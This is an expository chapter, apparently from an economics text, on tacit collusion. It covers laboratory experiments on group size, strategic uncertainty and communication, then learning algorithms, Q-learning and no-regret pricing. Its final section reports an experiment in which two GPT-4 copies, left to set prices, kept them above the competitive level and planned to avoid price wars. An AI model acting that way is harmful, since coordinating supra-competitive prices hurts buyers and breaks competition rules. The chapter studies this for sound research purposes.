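Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Some could change prices within hours, while others did so only daily or weekly. The faster retailers charged less for the same products. This is the pattern in the table, but speed may not be the cause, since a retailer with better software may also have lower costs. Using a model fitted to these data, Brown and MacKay estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5 per cent compared with simultaneous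 price-setting.

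## Whether firms reach the collusive outcome in the laboratory

Patient firms can sustain high prices, but they first have to reach them. A firm that charges the monopoly price sells nothing if a rival charges less, so each firm has to guess what the others will do before it sets its price. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several equilibrium strategies the others will play. It may well be the main reason firms that could sustain collusion never start.

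Real markets offer little direct evidence on whether firms reach the collusive outcome, because managers rarely write down what they expect of their rivals. In a laboratory, experimenters set the costs, the demand, the number of firms and the chance of another round, and decide whether participants can talk to each other. In the simplest experiments, everyone sees every price and nobody can enter the market, so hidden discounts and new competitors can't explain a failure to collude.

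### How much confidence collusion requires

Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product. A firm believes that each rival, independently, will follow grim trigger at the monopoly price with probability q and will otherwise undercut slightly. All firms that undercut charge the same price, and after any cut every firm prices at cost forever.

If the firm colludes, it earns something only when all n − 1 rivals collude too. It then gets its share of the total profit π in this round and every later one, so it expects

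q^(n−1) × (π/n)/(1 − δ).

If the firm undercuts, it sells in the first round whatever the others do, and earns nothing afterwards. It takes all of π if nobody else undercuts, half if one rival does, a third if two do, and so on. On average it earns

(π/n) × (1 + q + … + q^(n−1)).

With two firms, for example, it earns π with probability q and π/2 otherwise, which averages (π/2)(1 + q). Colluding is therefore at least as good as undercutting if

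q^(n−1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + q + … + q^(n−1).

If a firm has no doubts, q is 1 and the condition is met when δ is at least 1 − 1/n, the critical discount factor. A firm with doubts needs a higher δ. For two firms, the condition simplifies to q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, so the required confidence falls from 1 at a δ of 0.5 to 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.11 at 0.9.

The next table applies the formula to a δ of 5/6. It is an illustration, not a result from an experiment:

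| Number of firms | Required confidence in each rival (q) | Chance that all rivals collude at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | No q is enough | – |

When more firms share the collusive profit, each gains less from colluding, so it must be more confident that all its rivals will collude. Each extra firm also adds a rival that might not collude. Four firms that each think each rival is 70 per cent likely to collude would all undercut, even though they are more than patient enough to collude.

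The assumption that undercutters name the same price may slightly understate the payoff from undercutting. If a firm expected to undercut even the other undercutters, the required confidence would rise to 0.33 with two firms and 0.87 with four. The formula also assumes that everyone who wants to collude has the same price in mind.

### Markets with two to eight firms

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran nearly this kind of market with 168 students at the University of Exeter. In each market, 300 computerised buyers wanted one unit each and would pay up to 100. The students played firms with no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 100, and whoever charged the least served every buyer. Groups of two, four, six or eight students stayed together for at least 20 rounds, after which there was a 5/6 chance of each further round.

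In the main part of the experiment, the students first played 29 rounds without any contact. They then learned that they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, and played another 24. The table gives the average selling price, meaning the lowest price in the market, from the sixth round of play:

| Number of firms | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
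| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

When firms could not communicate, collusion partly held with two firms and broke down with four, as the belief threshold would predict. Two firms need little confidence in each other to collude, and they kept about half of the monopoly profit. With four firms, collusion requires a lot of confidence, and the price fell close to cost within five rounds.

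The match is looser than it looks, though, because students knew at the start that at least 20 rounds would follow. They could therefore expect about 25 rounds, rather than the 6 that a constant probability of 5/6 implies. If they counted on colluding for all 25, a confidence of 0.04 would have been enough with two firms and 0.40 with four. Four-firm groups must have had less confidence than that, lost it quickly, or disagreed about the price.

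Some students tried to lead the price up. When firms couldn't communicate, individual firms posted an average price of 18 in four-firm markets, 23 with six firms and 29 with eight, far above the actual selling prices. Fonseca and Normann explain that firms in larger groups tried more often to signal with a high price. But an attempt fails if even one firm doesn't follow, so the groups with the most signalling had the lowest selling prices.

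The average price in the duopolies was 50.4, about halfway to the monopoly price. Repeated attempts to raise prices that never quite succeeded could produce this average, so it does not show that pairs were colluding at 50. Without communication, no pair sold at 100 after the first five rounds, and pairs sold at 99 only 2 per cent of the time. Prices also varied a lot between pairs.

*Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns* (Orland, 2025) found the same difficulty in a more recent experiment. Fifty pairs of students set prices for 40 rounds, and they knew the number of rounds in advance. A firm paid a fixed cost in any round in which it sold something, so if two firms split the market, both paid it. In half of the pairs, firms with equal prices split the market. In the other half, a random draw gave the whole market to one of them, which saved the second fixed cost and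 should have made collusion more attractive.

Over 40 rounds, pairs of firms kept prices well above the competitive level on average but rarely reached the monopoly price. The one-round equilibrium price was about 3 and the monopoly price was 9. Selling prices averaged 5.34 under the rule that firms split the market and 4.89 under the random draw. Pairs charged equal prices about twice as often under the random draw, but many of those prices were low. Both firms charged one of the two highest prices in only 1.6 per cent of rounds under the splitting rule and 5 per cent under the random draw. Under each rule, more than half of the pairs never did so.

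### Repeated dilemmas and experience

Participants in market experiments can choose among many prices, so it is hard to tell whether they distrust each other or are aiming for different prices. The repeated prisoner's dilemma removes the second possibility because it has only one way to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments in which two players repeated this game until it ended at random. The data cover 2,415 participants, 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, and more than 157,000 choices.

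In these experiments, participants play one repeated game until it ends by chance, then start again with a new partner. Early studies in which people played only one such game found that the prospect of future rounds made little difference. The pooled data explain why. For the payoffs used in a well-known experiment of 1978, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round:

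| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners behave similarly whether the future matters little or a lot. With experience, they learn to defect when it matters little and to cooperate when it matters a lot.

Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when they could. By the fifteenth game, 53 per cent cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 17 per cent if it could not. The difference is large, but the 53 per cent rate contradicts the common assumption that players will collude whenever collusion is an equilibrium.

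The belief threshold explains much of the remaining variation in cooperation. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, it is the lowest probability of the partner playing grim trigger at which a player does as well by playing grim trigger as by always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation stays low when the threshold is above one half and becomes common only when it is far below. Cooperation was very high in one treatment with a threshold of about 0.05 and very low in another with a threshold of 0.80, although it was an equilibrium in both.

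Earlier games also affected cooperation. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they now faced somebody else. They were about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5. Both effects suggest that people use experience to judge how far they can trust the next partner and how much they stand to gain from trusting. A few early encounters could therefore lead groups near the threshold to develop very different habits.

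Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, asked 132 students how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. Each student played five repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 3/4. Mutual cooperation paid 90, mutual defection 80, and defecting alone 100. Cooperating alone paid either 70 or 0, depending on the treatment. The treatments also differed in whether players could chat for a minute before each game.

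The critical discount factor is 0.50 in every treatment, because it does not depend on the payoff for being let down. The belief threshold does. It is 1/3 when that payoff is 70 and 0.80 when it is 0:

| Payoff if let down | Chat | Required belief | Average belief, first and last game | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No | 0.33 | 0.55, 0.41 | 51% |
| 0 | No | 0.80 | 0.35, 0.16 | 22% |
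| 70 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.82, 0.82 | 97% |
| 0 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.85, 0.69 | 78% |

Without chat, players facing the higher threshold cooperated much less and also became more pessimistic. In the last treatment, beliefs began just above the threshold and ended below it, while cooperation fell from 87 per cent in the first game to 70 per cent in the last. These figures show that players still have some doubt after talking, and that the cost of being let down still affects people who have just promised to cooperate. They can't establish that each player followed the rule, because averages hide the differences between players and Andres did not pay them for accurate answers.

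### What another rival changes

The comparison of two firms with eight in price markets has a weakness as evidence about beliefs. More firms also means a smaller share for each, so collusion becomes less profitable as well as riskier. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, separated the two by keeping each player's payoffs the same in larger groups. A player's payoff depended on whether all the others cooperated, much as a single price cut is enough to ruin a cartel's sales:

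| Player's choice | All others cooperate | At least one other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $20 | $2 |
| Defect | $29 | $11 |

Defecting always pays $9 more in the current round. If everyone follows grim trigger, cooperating pays $9 more in each later round, and with a continuation probability of 3/4 a player can expect three later rounds, for a total of $27. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the probability that all the others cooperate is at least 9/27, or one third. A player with one partner must believe that the partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.33, while a player with three partners must believe this of each with a probability of at least 0.69, because 0.69³ is about one third.

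In a second version, defecting paid only $1 more. The same calculation gives a required confidence of 0.33 in groups of four and 0.69 in groups of ten. After 15 games of practice, players behaved as follows:

| Gain from defecting | Group size | Required confidence | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| $9 | 4 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
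| $1 | 4 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| $1 | 10 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.4% |

Adding two players almost eliminated cooperation, whereas group size would not have mattered if players had believed that the others would all act alike. The threshold also predicted well how much cooperation survived, since groups of two with a large temptation and groups of four with a small one had similar cooperation rates in later rounds. It predicted first rounds less well, because the small temptation led many more people to try cooperating. Those attempts often failed. In groups of ten, more than a third of the players began by cooperating, but nobody was ever in a group where all nine others did.

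A change in group size affected experienced players too. Boczoń and colleagues had some participants play ten games in groups of four and then, without warning, ten in pairs. First-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 per cent. When other participants moved from pairs to groups of four, cooperation stayed at 60 per cent at first, then fell to 17 per cent over the next ten games. A merger also reduces the number of firms, but it usually changes their costs and market shares as well.

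Experiments have broadly shown that the number of firms in an oligopoly affects collusion, but it took longer to establish how much difference a fourth firm makes beyond a third. In 2004, Steffen Huck and co-authors summed up the evidence on Cournot markets as "two are few and four are many". Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones involving 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. This held under both Bertrand and Cournot competition, whether or not the firms were identical.

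With more than two firms and no communication, the average outcome may even be more competitive than the one-round equilibrium. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, collected 18 oligopoly studies with 1,339 participants who knew when their game would end. The average was −0.15 on a scale where 0 is the one-round equilibrium and 1 is full collusion. It was about zero where participants did not see each other's individual profits, and −0.53 where they did.

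One explanation is that firms copy whichever rival earned the most in a round. In a Cournot market, that is the firm that produced the most, so copying it drives the price down for everyone. Only about a quarter of the treatments had the usual feature of price competition with differentiated products, that a firm does best to charge more when its rivals do. The average is therefore better evidence about Cournot markets than Bertrand ones. Still, it suggests that more openness does not always help firms collude. Although seeing rivals' prices helps a firm detect a cut, seeing their profits can encourage it to undercut too.

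### What talking changes

In theory, talk without binding contracts should often make no difference to which prices firms can sustain, because a promise to charge 100 does not reduce the profit from charging 99. Talk may even weaken collusion. Farrell and Maskin pointed out that firms that can talk can also call off a price war, which makes the threat of one less likely to deter undercutting.

Fonseca and Normann first ran 24 markets without communication, and prices rose in all of them once the students could chat. In 14 of these markets, all firms charged 100 in the first round after talking. Students usually proposed that price immediately, and one noted that there was "no point going down to 0-10". Talking let the students agree on a price and trust each other to charge it.

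In five markets, firms repeatedly took turns instead of all charging the same price. One firm charged 99 and served every customer while the others charged 100, and in the next round another firm charged 99. This requires slightly more patience, because a firm has to wait for its profit. But Fonseca and Normann found no cheating while firms were taking turns.

Talk raised the price most in four-firm markets, by 75, compared with 43 for two firms and 54 for eight. Two firms already do fairly well without talking, and eight have trouble keeping their promises even when they talk. If firms weigh this gain against the legal risk of forming a cartel, medium-sized groups may be the most tempted to form one. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. There were only six markets of each size, and the difference between two firms and four just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

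Boczoń and colleagues tested the effect of communication in the setting where players had cooperated least, groups of four with a gain of $9 from defecting. When players could chat before each game, cooperation rose from 3.5 to 98.8 per cent in the first round and from 0.6 to 80.6 per cent in later rounds. The payoffs and the players' patience had not changed, so doubts about each other must have held them back before.

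Talk had much less effect when the continuation probability was 1/2, where cooperation in this game is worthwhile only for a player who is certain that the others will cooperate. With chat, 30 per cent still cooperated in the first round, but only 4 per cent did so later. Although talk can remove most of the doubt about an agreement that would hold, it does not make people keep an agreement that depends on perfect trust.

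The eight-firm price markets seem to contradict this, because prices averaged 55 with talk even though the discount factor of 5/6 is below the critical value of 7/8. The students in these markets knew that many rounds would follow, so they had more to lose early on. Prices also fell, to an average of 39 in the last five rounds, and eight firms was the only group size with a statistically clear downward trend.

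Talk between firms can keep prices high after it stops. In six further four-firm markets, Fonseca and Normann allowed chat and then removed it. The average price was 89.0 with chat and 67.0 afterwards, compared with 6.0 in four-firm markets where the firms had never talked. Practice alone does not explain this, since groups that played both parts without chat averaged 2.8 in the first part and 5.7 in the second. After the chat ended, the students still knew which price to charge and that the others would charge it.

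The effect varied widely across markets, and prices fell over time after communication ended, so it might not have lasted much longer. But it makes explicit and tacit collusion harder to tell apart, because an outsider who saw only the second part would find four firms charging high prices without communicating.

### What happens after a price cut

Most of the calculations assume grim trigger, which is harsher than the way people usually respond to cheating. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which all firms had charged 100 before at least one cheated by charging 99. In eight of these cases, the price did not fall further in the next round. The cheated firms complained, the cheat often apologised, and in one pair the cheat offered the other firm the next round's sales. Renegotiation did not make agreements worthless in these markets, although the theoretical objection implies that it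 could. According to Fonseca and Normann, an experiment by David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn even found more price agreements when participants could renegotiate.

Forgiving a firm that cheats can fail to restore collusion, especially in a large group. One eight-firm market charged 100 for 12 rounds before a firm cut to 99. Another firm threatened a price war, the first apologised, and everyone agreed to go back to 100. In the next round, the same firm and another cheated, and a third did so a round later. After more cuts, two firms carried out the threat and charged zero, but the others had never agreed on a punishment, and by then it looked like further undercutting in a collapsing market. The price averaged 38 for the remaining seven rounds.

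Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, studied price cuts and the responses to them in duopolies where the firms took turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. The 82 students could charge whole-number prices from 0 to 10, and the monopoly price was 5. In the equilibrium that survives renegotiation, a firm responds to a cut to 4 by lowering its own price straight to 1, after which both firms soon return to 5.

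When their rival charged 5, students stayed at 5 about three times in four. In 158 cases where the rival charged 4, students responded with 3 about 69 per cent of the time and never with 1. They most often responded to 3 with 2, and to 2 with 1. The students therefore cooperated as in the steady equilibrium, but once somebody had cut, prices fell one step at a time, as in an Edgeworth cycle.

Bruttel mainly wanted to know whether the distance between firms' patience and the critical discount factor matters for collusion. In theory, it doesn't, as long as the firms are patient enough. In one version of the game, the critical discount factor was 0.58. In the other, the firm with the higher price earned a small profit instead of nothing, so a price war hurt less and the critical discount factor rose to 0.78. The students played 50 rounds and were paid at the end, so their own discount factor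 was practically 1 until the last few rounds.

Over the first 33 rounds, pairs broke off established cooperation 0.68 times on average in the first version and 1.50 times in the second. Cooperation also tended to last longer in the first version (11.5 rounds against 8.7), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The result modestly supports the practice of using the critical discount factor to rank markets by how fragile collusion is. Strategic uncertainty could explain why this can work, because two firms that only just meet the critical factor need nearly complete trust in each other, while more patient firms can tolerate some doubt.

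### Students, small sums and short games

Most participants in these experiments were students, who may not behave like managers with years of experience in one industry. Managers know more about their rivals, and they answer to owners who may replace them after a bad quarter. Their experience would not necessarily make them better at colluding. In the experiments surveyed by Dal Bó and Fréchette, experience increased cooperation only where conditions already favoured it, and made people defect more in unfavourable conditions. However, those participants had practised a laboratory game for only an hour or so, so the finding may not apply to managers who have known a particular competitor for a decade.

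The sums were also small. Students in the price markets earned £13.71 on average for about an hour. In a duopoly, sharing the market at a price of 100 paid each student 30 pence a round, and undercutting once added about 29 pence. But multiplying all profits by a thousand would not change the belief threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no sign that the scale of the payoffs affected cooperation in their data, and Bruttel cites reviews in which higher stakes rarely changed behaviour.

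These findings answer the objection only for the amounts that researchers can afford to pay. A price war that might bankrupt a firm, or an agreement that might send its manager to prison, could change behaviour in ways that a few extra pounds do not. The risk of punishment matters most for the results on communication, because participants could use the chat rooms without fearing a competition authority.

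The short length of the games is a more serious problem, because it changes the threshold. With a continuation probability of 5/6, four firms need a confidence of 0.78 in each rival. If they set prices every day and interest is 10 per cent a year, they need only about 0.07 by the same formula, and even ten firms need only 0.43. A patient firm loses so little by trying a high price once that it should be willing to do so even if success is unlikely. The failure of four students to raise prices without communicating may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for four petrol stations to do so.

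Longer sessions alone do not settle whether firms collude. Many of Bruttel's students reported becoming bored somewhere between rounds 25 and 40, and some apparently cut their prices to make something happen. Orland's pairs rarely settled on high prices in 40 rounds, but they knew when the game would end.

Laboratory markets also leave out much that makes collusion harder. The students in the price markets had identical costs, faced constant demand and could see every price, while real firms may face secret discounts and new entrants. But real firms can usually look back on years of each other's prices, much as the groups that had once talked could draw on their earlier agreement.

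Because there are influences in both directions, the number of firms at which silent collusion fails in the laboratory is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Fonseca and Normann warn against treating their results as exact quantities. The comparisons are more dependable because the experimenters changed one condition and kept the rest the same. Adding rivals made collusion harder in several kinds of game, and letting firms talk made it much easier when they had enough to lose from cheating.

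## Firms and software that learn their prices

In equilibrium, no firm wants to change its price, but firms have to find those prices first. Most start without knowing demand or their rivals' plans, so they try prices, look at the results and adjust. Some now use software to do this. Simple adjustment rules drive prices down to cost or close to it, but some kinds of software keep prices far higher, and researchers disagree about why.

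### Best replies and imitation

A short-sighted firm might charge whatever would have been most profitable against its rival's last price. Suppose both firms in the seven-price market do this in every round, starting from 4/6 and 2/6:

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 and later | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

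Each firm misjudges its rival in rounds 2 and 3 because the rival has since changed its price. From any pair of starting prices above zero, the price still reaches 1/6, one step above cost, by the fourth round.

A longer memory delays the fall in prices but doesn't prevent it. In fictitious play, a firm gives the best reply to all of its rival's past prices, treating each as equally likely to be the next one. If both firms start at 3/6, they charge 2/6 for three or four rounds, because the rival's past price of 3/6 still makes 2/6 look profitable, and then they charge 1/6.

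Firms that know little about demand might instead copy whichever firm earned the most in the last round. If A charges 3/6 and B charges 2/6, B earns 8 and A earns nothing, so A copies 2/6. Both then earn 4, so neither has a higher earner to copy and the price stays at 2/6, although either firm would gain by cutting to 1/6.

Occasional experiments change this, because they let prices fall but not recover. A firm that tries a higher price sells nothing and returns to its old price. A firm that cuts its price to 1/6 earns 5 while its rival earns nothing, so the rival makes the same cut.

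Imitation can even move firms away from an equilibrium. When buyers want one unit in total at any price, two firms that both charge 2 split the sales and earn 1 each. If one firm cuts its price to 1, it makes all the sales but still earns 1. Its rival now earns nothing and copies the cut, which leaves each firm earning 0.5.

### Two kinds of regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by its regret, which is the extra profit a firm would have made with different prices if its rival's prices had stayed the same. External regret compares the firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned over all rounds. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each price, such as 59 whenever the firm charged 60 and 29 whenever it charged 30. A learner has no regret of a given kind if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time.

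The difference matters a great deal for pricing. Suppose one buyer wants one unit per round and will pay up to 60, there are no costs, and two firms always charge the same price as each other, going through 60, 30, 20 and 15:

| Price of both firms | Profit of each | If one firm always charged 59 | If one firm always charged one less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 59 | 59 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 | 29 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
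| 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 62.5 | 59 | 121 |

The best single price, 59, would have earned less than the firm did, so the firm has no external regret. Its swap regret is 58.5, because it could have undercut its rival by one in every round.

### What learners without regret can earn

Two firms could repeat these four rounds for ever without external regret, and each would earn 26 per cent of the monopoly profit. In February 2026, Maiti and colleagues proved that for any demand curve that does not rise with price, two learners without external regret can each keep at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or 3.4 per cent, where e is about 2.718. For several common curves, they computed that the most each firm can earn is about 1/e of the monopoly profit, or 37 per cent.

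A short calculation shows where 1/e comes from. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 1. High prices have to be rare enough that a firm can't profit much by switching to a single price, so let both firms charge the same random price, which is at least p with probability B/p for any p from B to 1. A firm that switched to a single price just below p would sell with probability B/p and earn about B, whichever p it chose. If it keeps charging the shared random price, it earns half the average price, or B(1 + ln(1/B))/2. This is at least B as long as B is no more than 1/e, and at that limit each firm earns exactly 1/e.

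With n firms, each gets only 1/n of the average price, while a firm that switched to a single lower price would still take the whole market. B can then be at most e^(1 − n), which gives these limits:

| Number of firms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit, as a share of the monopoly profit | 74% | 41% | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |

Maiti and colleagues prove that attainable profit shrinks exponentially with the number of firms for other demand curves too.

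In the seven-price market, even two learners without external regret end at 1/6 or below. A firm that serves the whole market at 1/6 earns 5, more than half of the monopoly profit of 9, so a firm that often shared the market at a higher price would regret not having charged 1/6 throughout. Such learners can end at high prices only if the price grid is fine enough that the lowest profitable price earns little.

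Two learners without swap regret drive the price to cost or at most two price steps above it. If both often charge 60, each learns to charge 59 instead, then 58, and so on until another cut is no longer profitable. In the long run their prices form a correlated equilibrium, an outcome that a mediator could arrange through private recommendations, and firms with equal costs earn little or no profit in any such equilibrium. In a duopoly, one such learner is not always enough to bring the price down, because it can share high prices with a rival that has no external regret but still has swap regret. In markets with three or more firms, two learners without swap regret are enough to bring the price down for everyone.

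### What can happen and what a given program does

The result on external regret shows that a pair of learners with high prices exists, but not that any program a firm might install would behave this way. For example, a learner could follow the four-round script as long as its rival does and otherwise switch to an ordinary learning rule. This learner would satisfy the definition, but only because someone had written the script into it.

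Multiplicative weights, a common learning program, is more likely to choose a price the better that price would have done in past rounds. The script requires both programs to keep choosing the same price in the same round, which two programs of this kind would not do because they draw their prices independently. Nisan and Zerah ran this program and one other standard learner in the logit duopoly, the market with differentiated products and a one-round price of about 1.47 in its usual version. Both programs reached the one-round price. But their June 2026 paper also proves that other learners without external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices if buyers cannot leave the market.

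Nisan and Zerah then found a property that rules out high prices and is easy for a program to meet. A price is empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every round so far. They call a learner domination-avoiding if it almost never uses such prices. When two of these learners compete in the logit market, they repeatedly eliminate dominated prices through experience and end near the one-round equilibrium. Domination-avoiding learners include fictitious play, multiplicative weights and every learner without swap regret.

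When firms have unequal costs, even the absence of swap regret does not determine the price. Maiti and colleagues had two programs without swap regret compete for ten million rounds in a market where buyers pay up to 1 and the first firm has no costs. When the second firm's cost was 0.50, the first most often charged about 0.50, as expected. When the second firm's cost was 1, the first most often charged about 0.80, although it could have charged nearly 1. The price also depended on how fast each program learned.

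### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a learner without swap regret faces a firm that draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever the learner does. The four prices from the earlier example are enough to show how this can keep prices high.

Suppose firm B charges 60, 30, 20 or 15 with equal probability in every round. Firm A's program learns which price is best against this mixture. At 59, firm A sells one time in four and earns 14.75 on average. At 29 it sells twice as often but earns only 14.5, at 19 it earns 14.25, and at 14 it earns 14. The program therefore settles on 59. Firm B then makes the sale whenever it charges 30, 20 or 15, and earns 16.25 on average. Together the firms earn about half of the monopoly profit.

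Neither firm threatens the other, since A makes its best reply and B never reacts. B could earn 58 in the next round by charging 58, but if it kept doing so, A's program would learn to undercut that price. B's external regret is therefore large, but it is a poor guide to what B should do because it is calculated with A's prices held fixed.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this arrangement can be an equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither firm would gain by replacing its program with another from the class they study. This result is a reason to reconsider economists' usual view that collusion requires a threat.

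### How Q-learning works

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on pricing software. Two programs competed in the logit duopoly using Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. They were not given the demand function, could not communicate and had no instruction to collude.

Each program keeps a table of numbers. A row stands for the two prices charged in the last round, and a column for a price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The number in a cell is the program's current estimate of all discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then continuing with the best prices it knows. After each round, the program changes only the cell it has just used:

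new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row).

The learning rate α determines how much a single result changes the old value. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old value is 5. The program earns 0.30, and the highest value in the next row is 5.2. The profit plus the discounted future value is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

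The program also has to try prices with lower estimated values, because it learns what a price earns only by charging it. At first it chooses prices at random. The share of random choices then falls towards zero, and the program increasingly charges the price with the highest value in the current row.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, which is more than 2,300 years for a firm that reprices once a day. A firm would therefore have to train such a program in a simulation before using it.

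On average, the programs' profits ended 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the one-round profit to the monopoly profit, depending on the settings. Substantial collusion remained with three or four firms. When the programs were less patient, with δ at 0.35, too low for grim trigger to support the monopoly price in this market, the figure fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of what remained.

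Calvano and colleagues also found that undercutting led to a limited period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to the old level. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Retaliation or incomplete learning

Prices can also stay high because a program has never learned that cutting them would be profitable. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs in a Cournot market restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, so they could not have been punishing anyone. To test for this possibility, Calvano and colleagues checked whether either of their own programs could have done better against the other's final strategy. With one representative setting, neither program could have done better in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from not using the best strategy was only 0.2 per cent.

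Later work gave more weight to incomplete learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of programs without memory. They charged competitive prices if they learned after each round what every price would have earned, but high prices if they learned only what their own price had earned. A program of the second kind may try a low price just when its rival is trying one too, get a poor result and rarely test that price again.

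*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, then stopped all further learning. When one program was forced to undercut for a single round, its rival's price fell in 99 per cent of pairs, by 0.30 on average from about 1.78. Both programs returned to their earlier pricing in 98 per cent of pairs, after about five rounds on average. The initial undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. These first results confirm the earlier experiment.

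But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded in almost the same way. They acknowledge that a strategy could in theory punish any departure, but a firm protecting a high price has little reason to punish an increase. In 89 per cent of pairs, the two programs' strategies led back to the same pattern of prices from every one of the 225 possible situations, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

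The programs also did badly with unfamiliar rivals, since each had adapted to one particular partner. When the rival followed grim trigger and started at a high price, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it within four rounds and lost its cooperation for good. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the one-round price and the monopoly price.

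They calculated that the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed strategy would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues reported only a tiny loss, apparently because their check changed one price at a time in the situations the programs normally reached. It left out the situations that repeated undercutting leads to, so the two results are compatible. When five pairs trained for longer, with the original stopping rule, the possible gain was still 10.4 per cent.

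Incomplete learning now looks like the better explanation for these programs' high prices, although the rival's response makes the simplest price cut unprofitable. Nisan and Zerah instead attribute the high prices to foresight, because a Q-learning program can learn that a price cut leads to a situation with low profits later. This fits the effect of patience in the 2020 experiment but cannot explain high prices among programs with no memory.

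Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, also assume that the programs retaliate. They deduct a penalty from a program's reward if its pricing depends on whether its rival has just defected, and report much less collusion. This does not establish that the programs were retaliating, because the penalty would probably also disrupt a pair that had merely adapted to each other.

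Few firms may be using plain Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) points out that it is complicated, slow to train and less profitable than simpler methods. The paper studies firms that post random prices for a while, estimate demand from the results and then charge the price that looks best. These firms can also end up with high prices, particularly if their early prices lie close together. A program that leaves rivals out of its estimate can understate how much buyers care about price, because each firm loses few customers when both raise their prices together. Self-learning software of some kind is fairly common, however. Normann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that 27 per cent of companies offering repricing software describe their programs as self-learning.

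### Language models as sellers

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can set prices in a market without being trained there. A firm can describe the market in words and ask for a price. Fish and co-authors did this with GPT-4 in the logit duopoly, and Garra describes the experiment in detail. Two copies of the model set prices for 300 rounds. They were given past prices and their own sales but not the demand curve. After each round, each copy wrote plans to use later.

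Fish and co-authors tried two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the one-round equilibrium under both. Each set called for the highest long-run profit. The first added a warning against undermining profitability, and many of its runs came close to the monopoly profit. The second mentioned that a lower price sells more, and led to lower prices than the first. The models' written plans often included concerns about price wars. When the experimenters went back to an earlier round and inserted such a concern into a model's notes, the model's next prices were higher, so the written plans affected behaviour.

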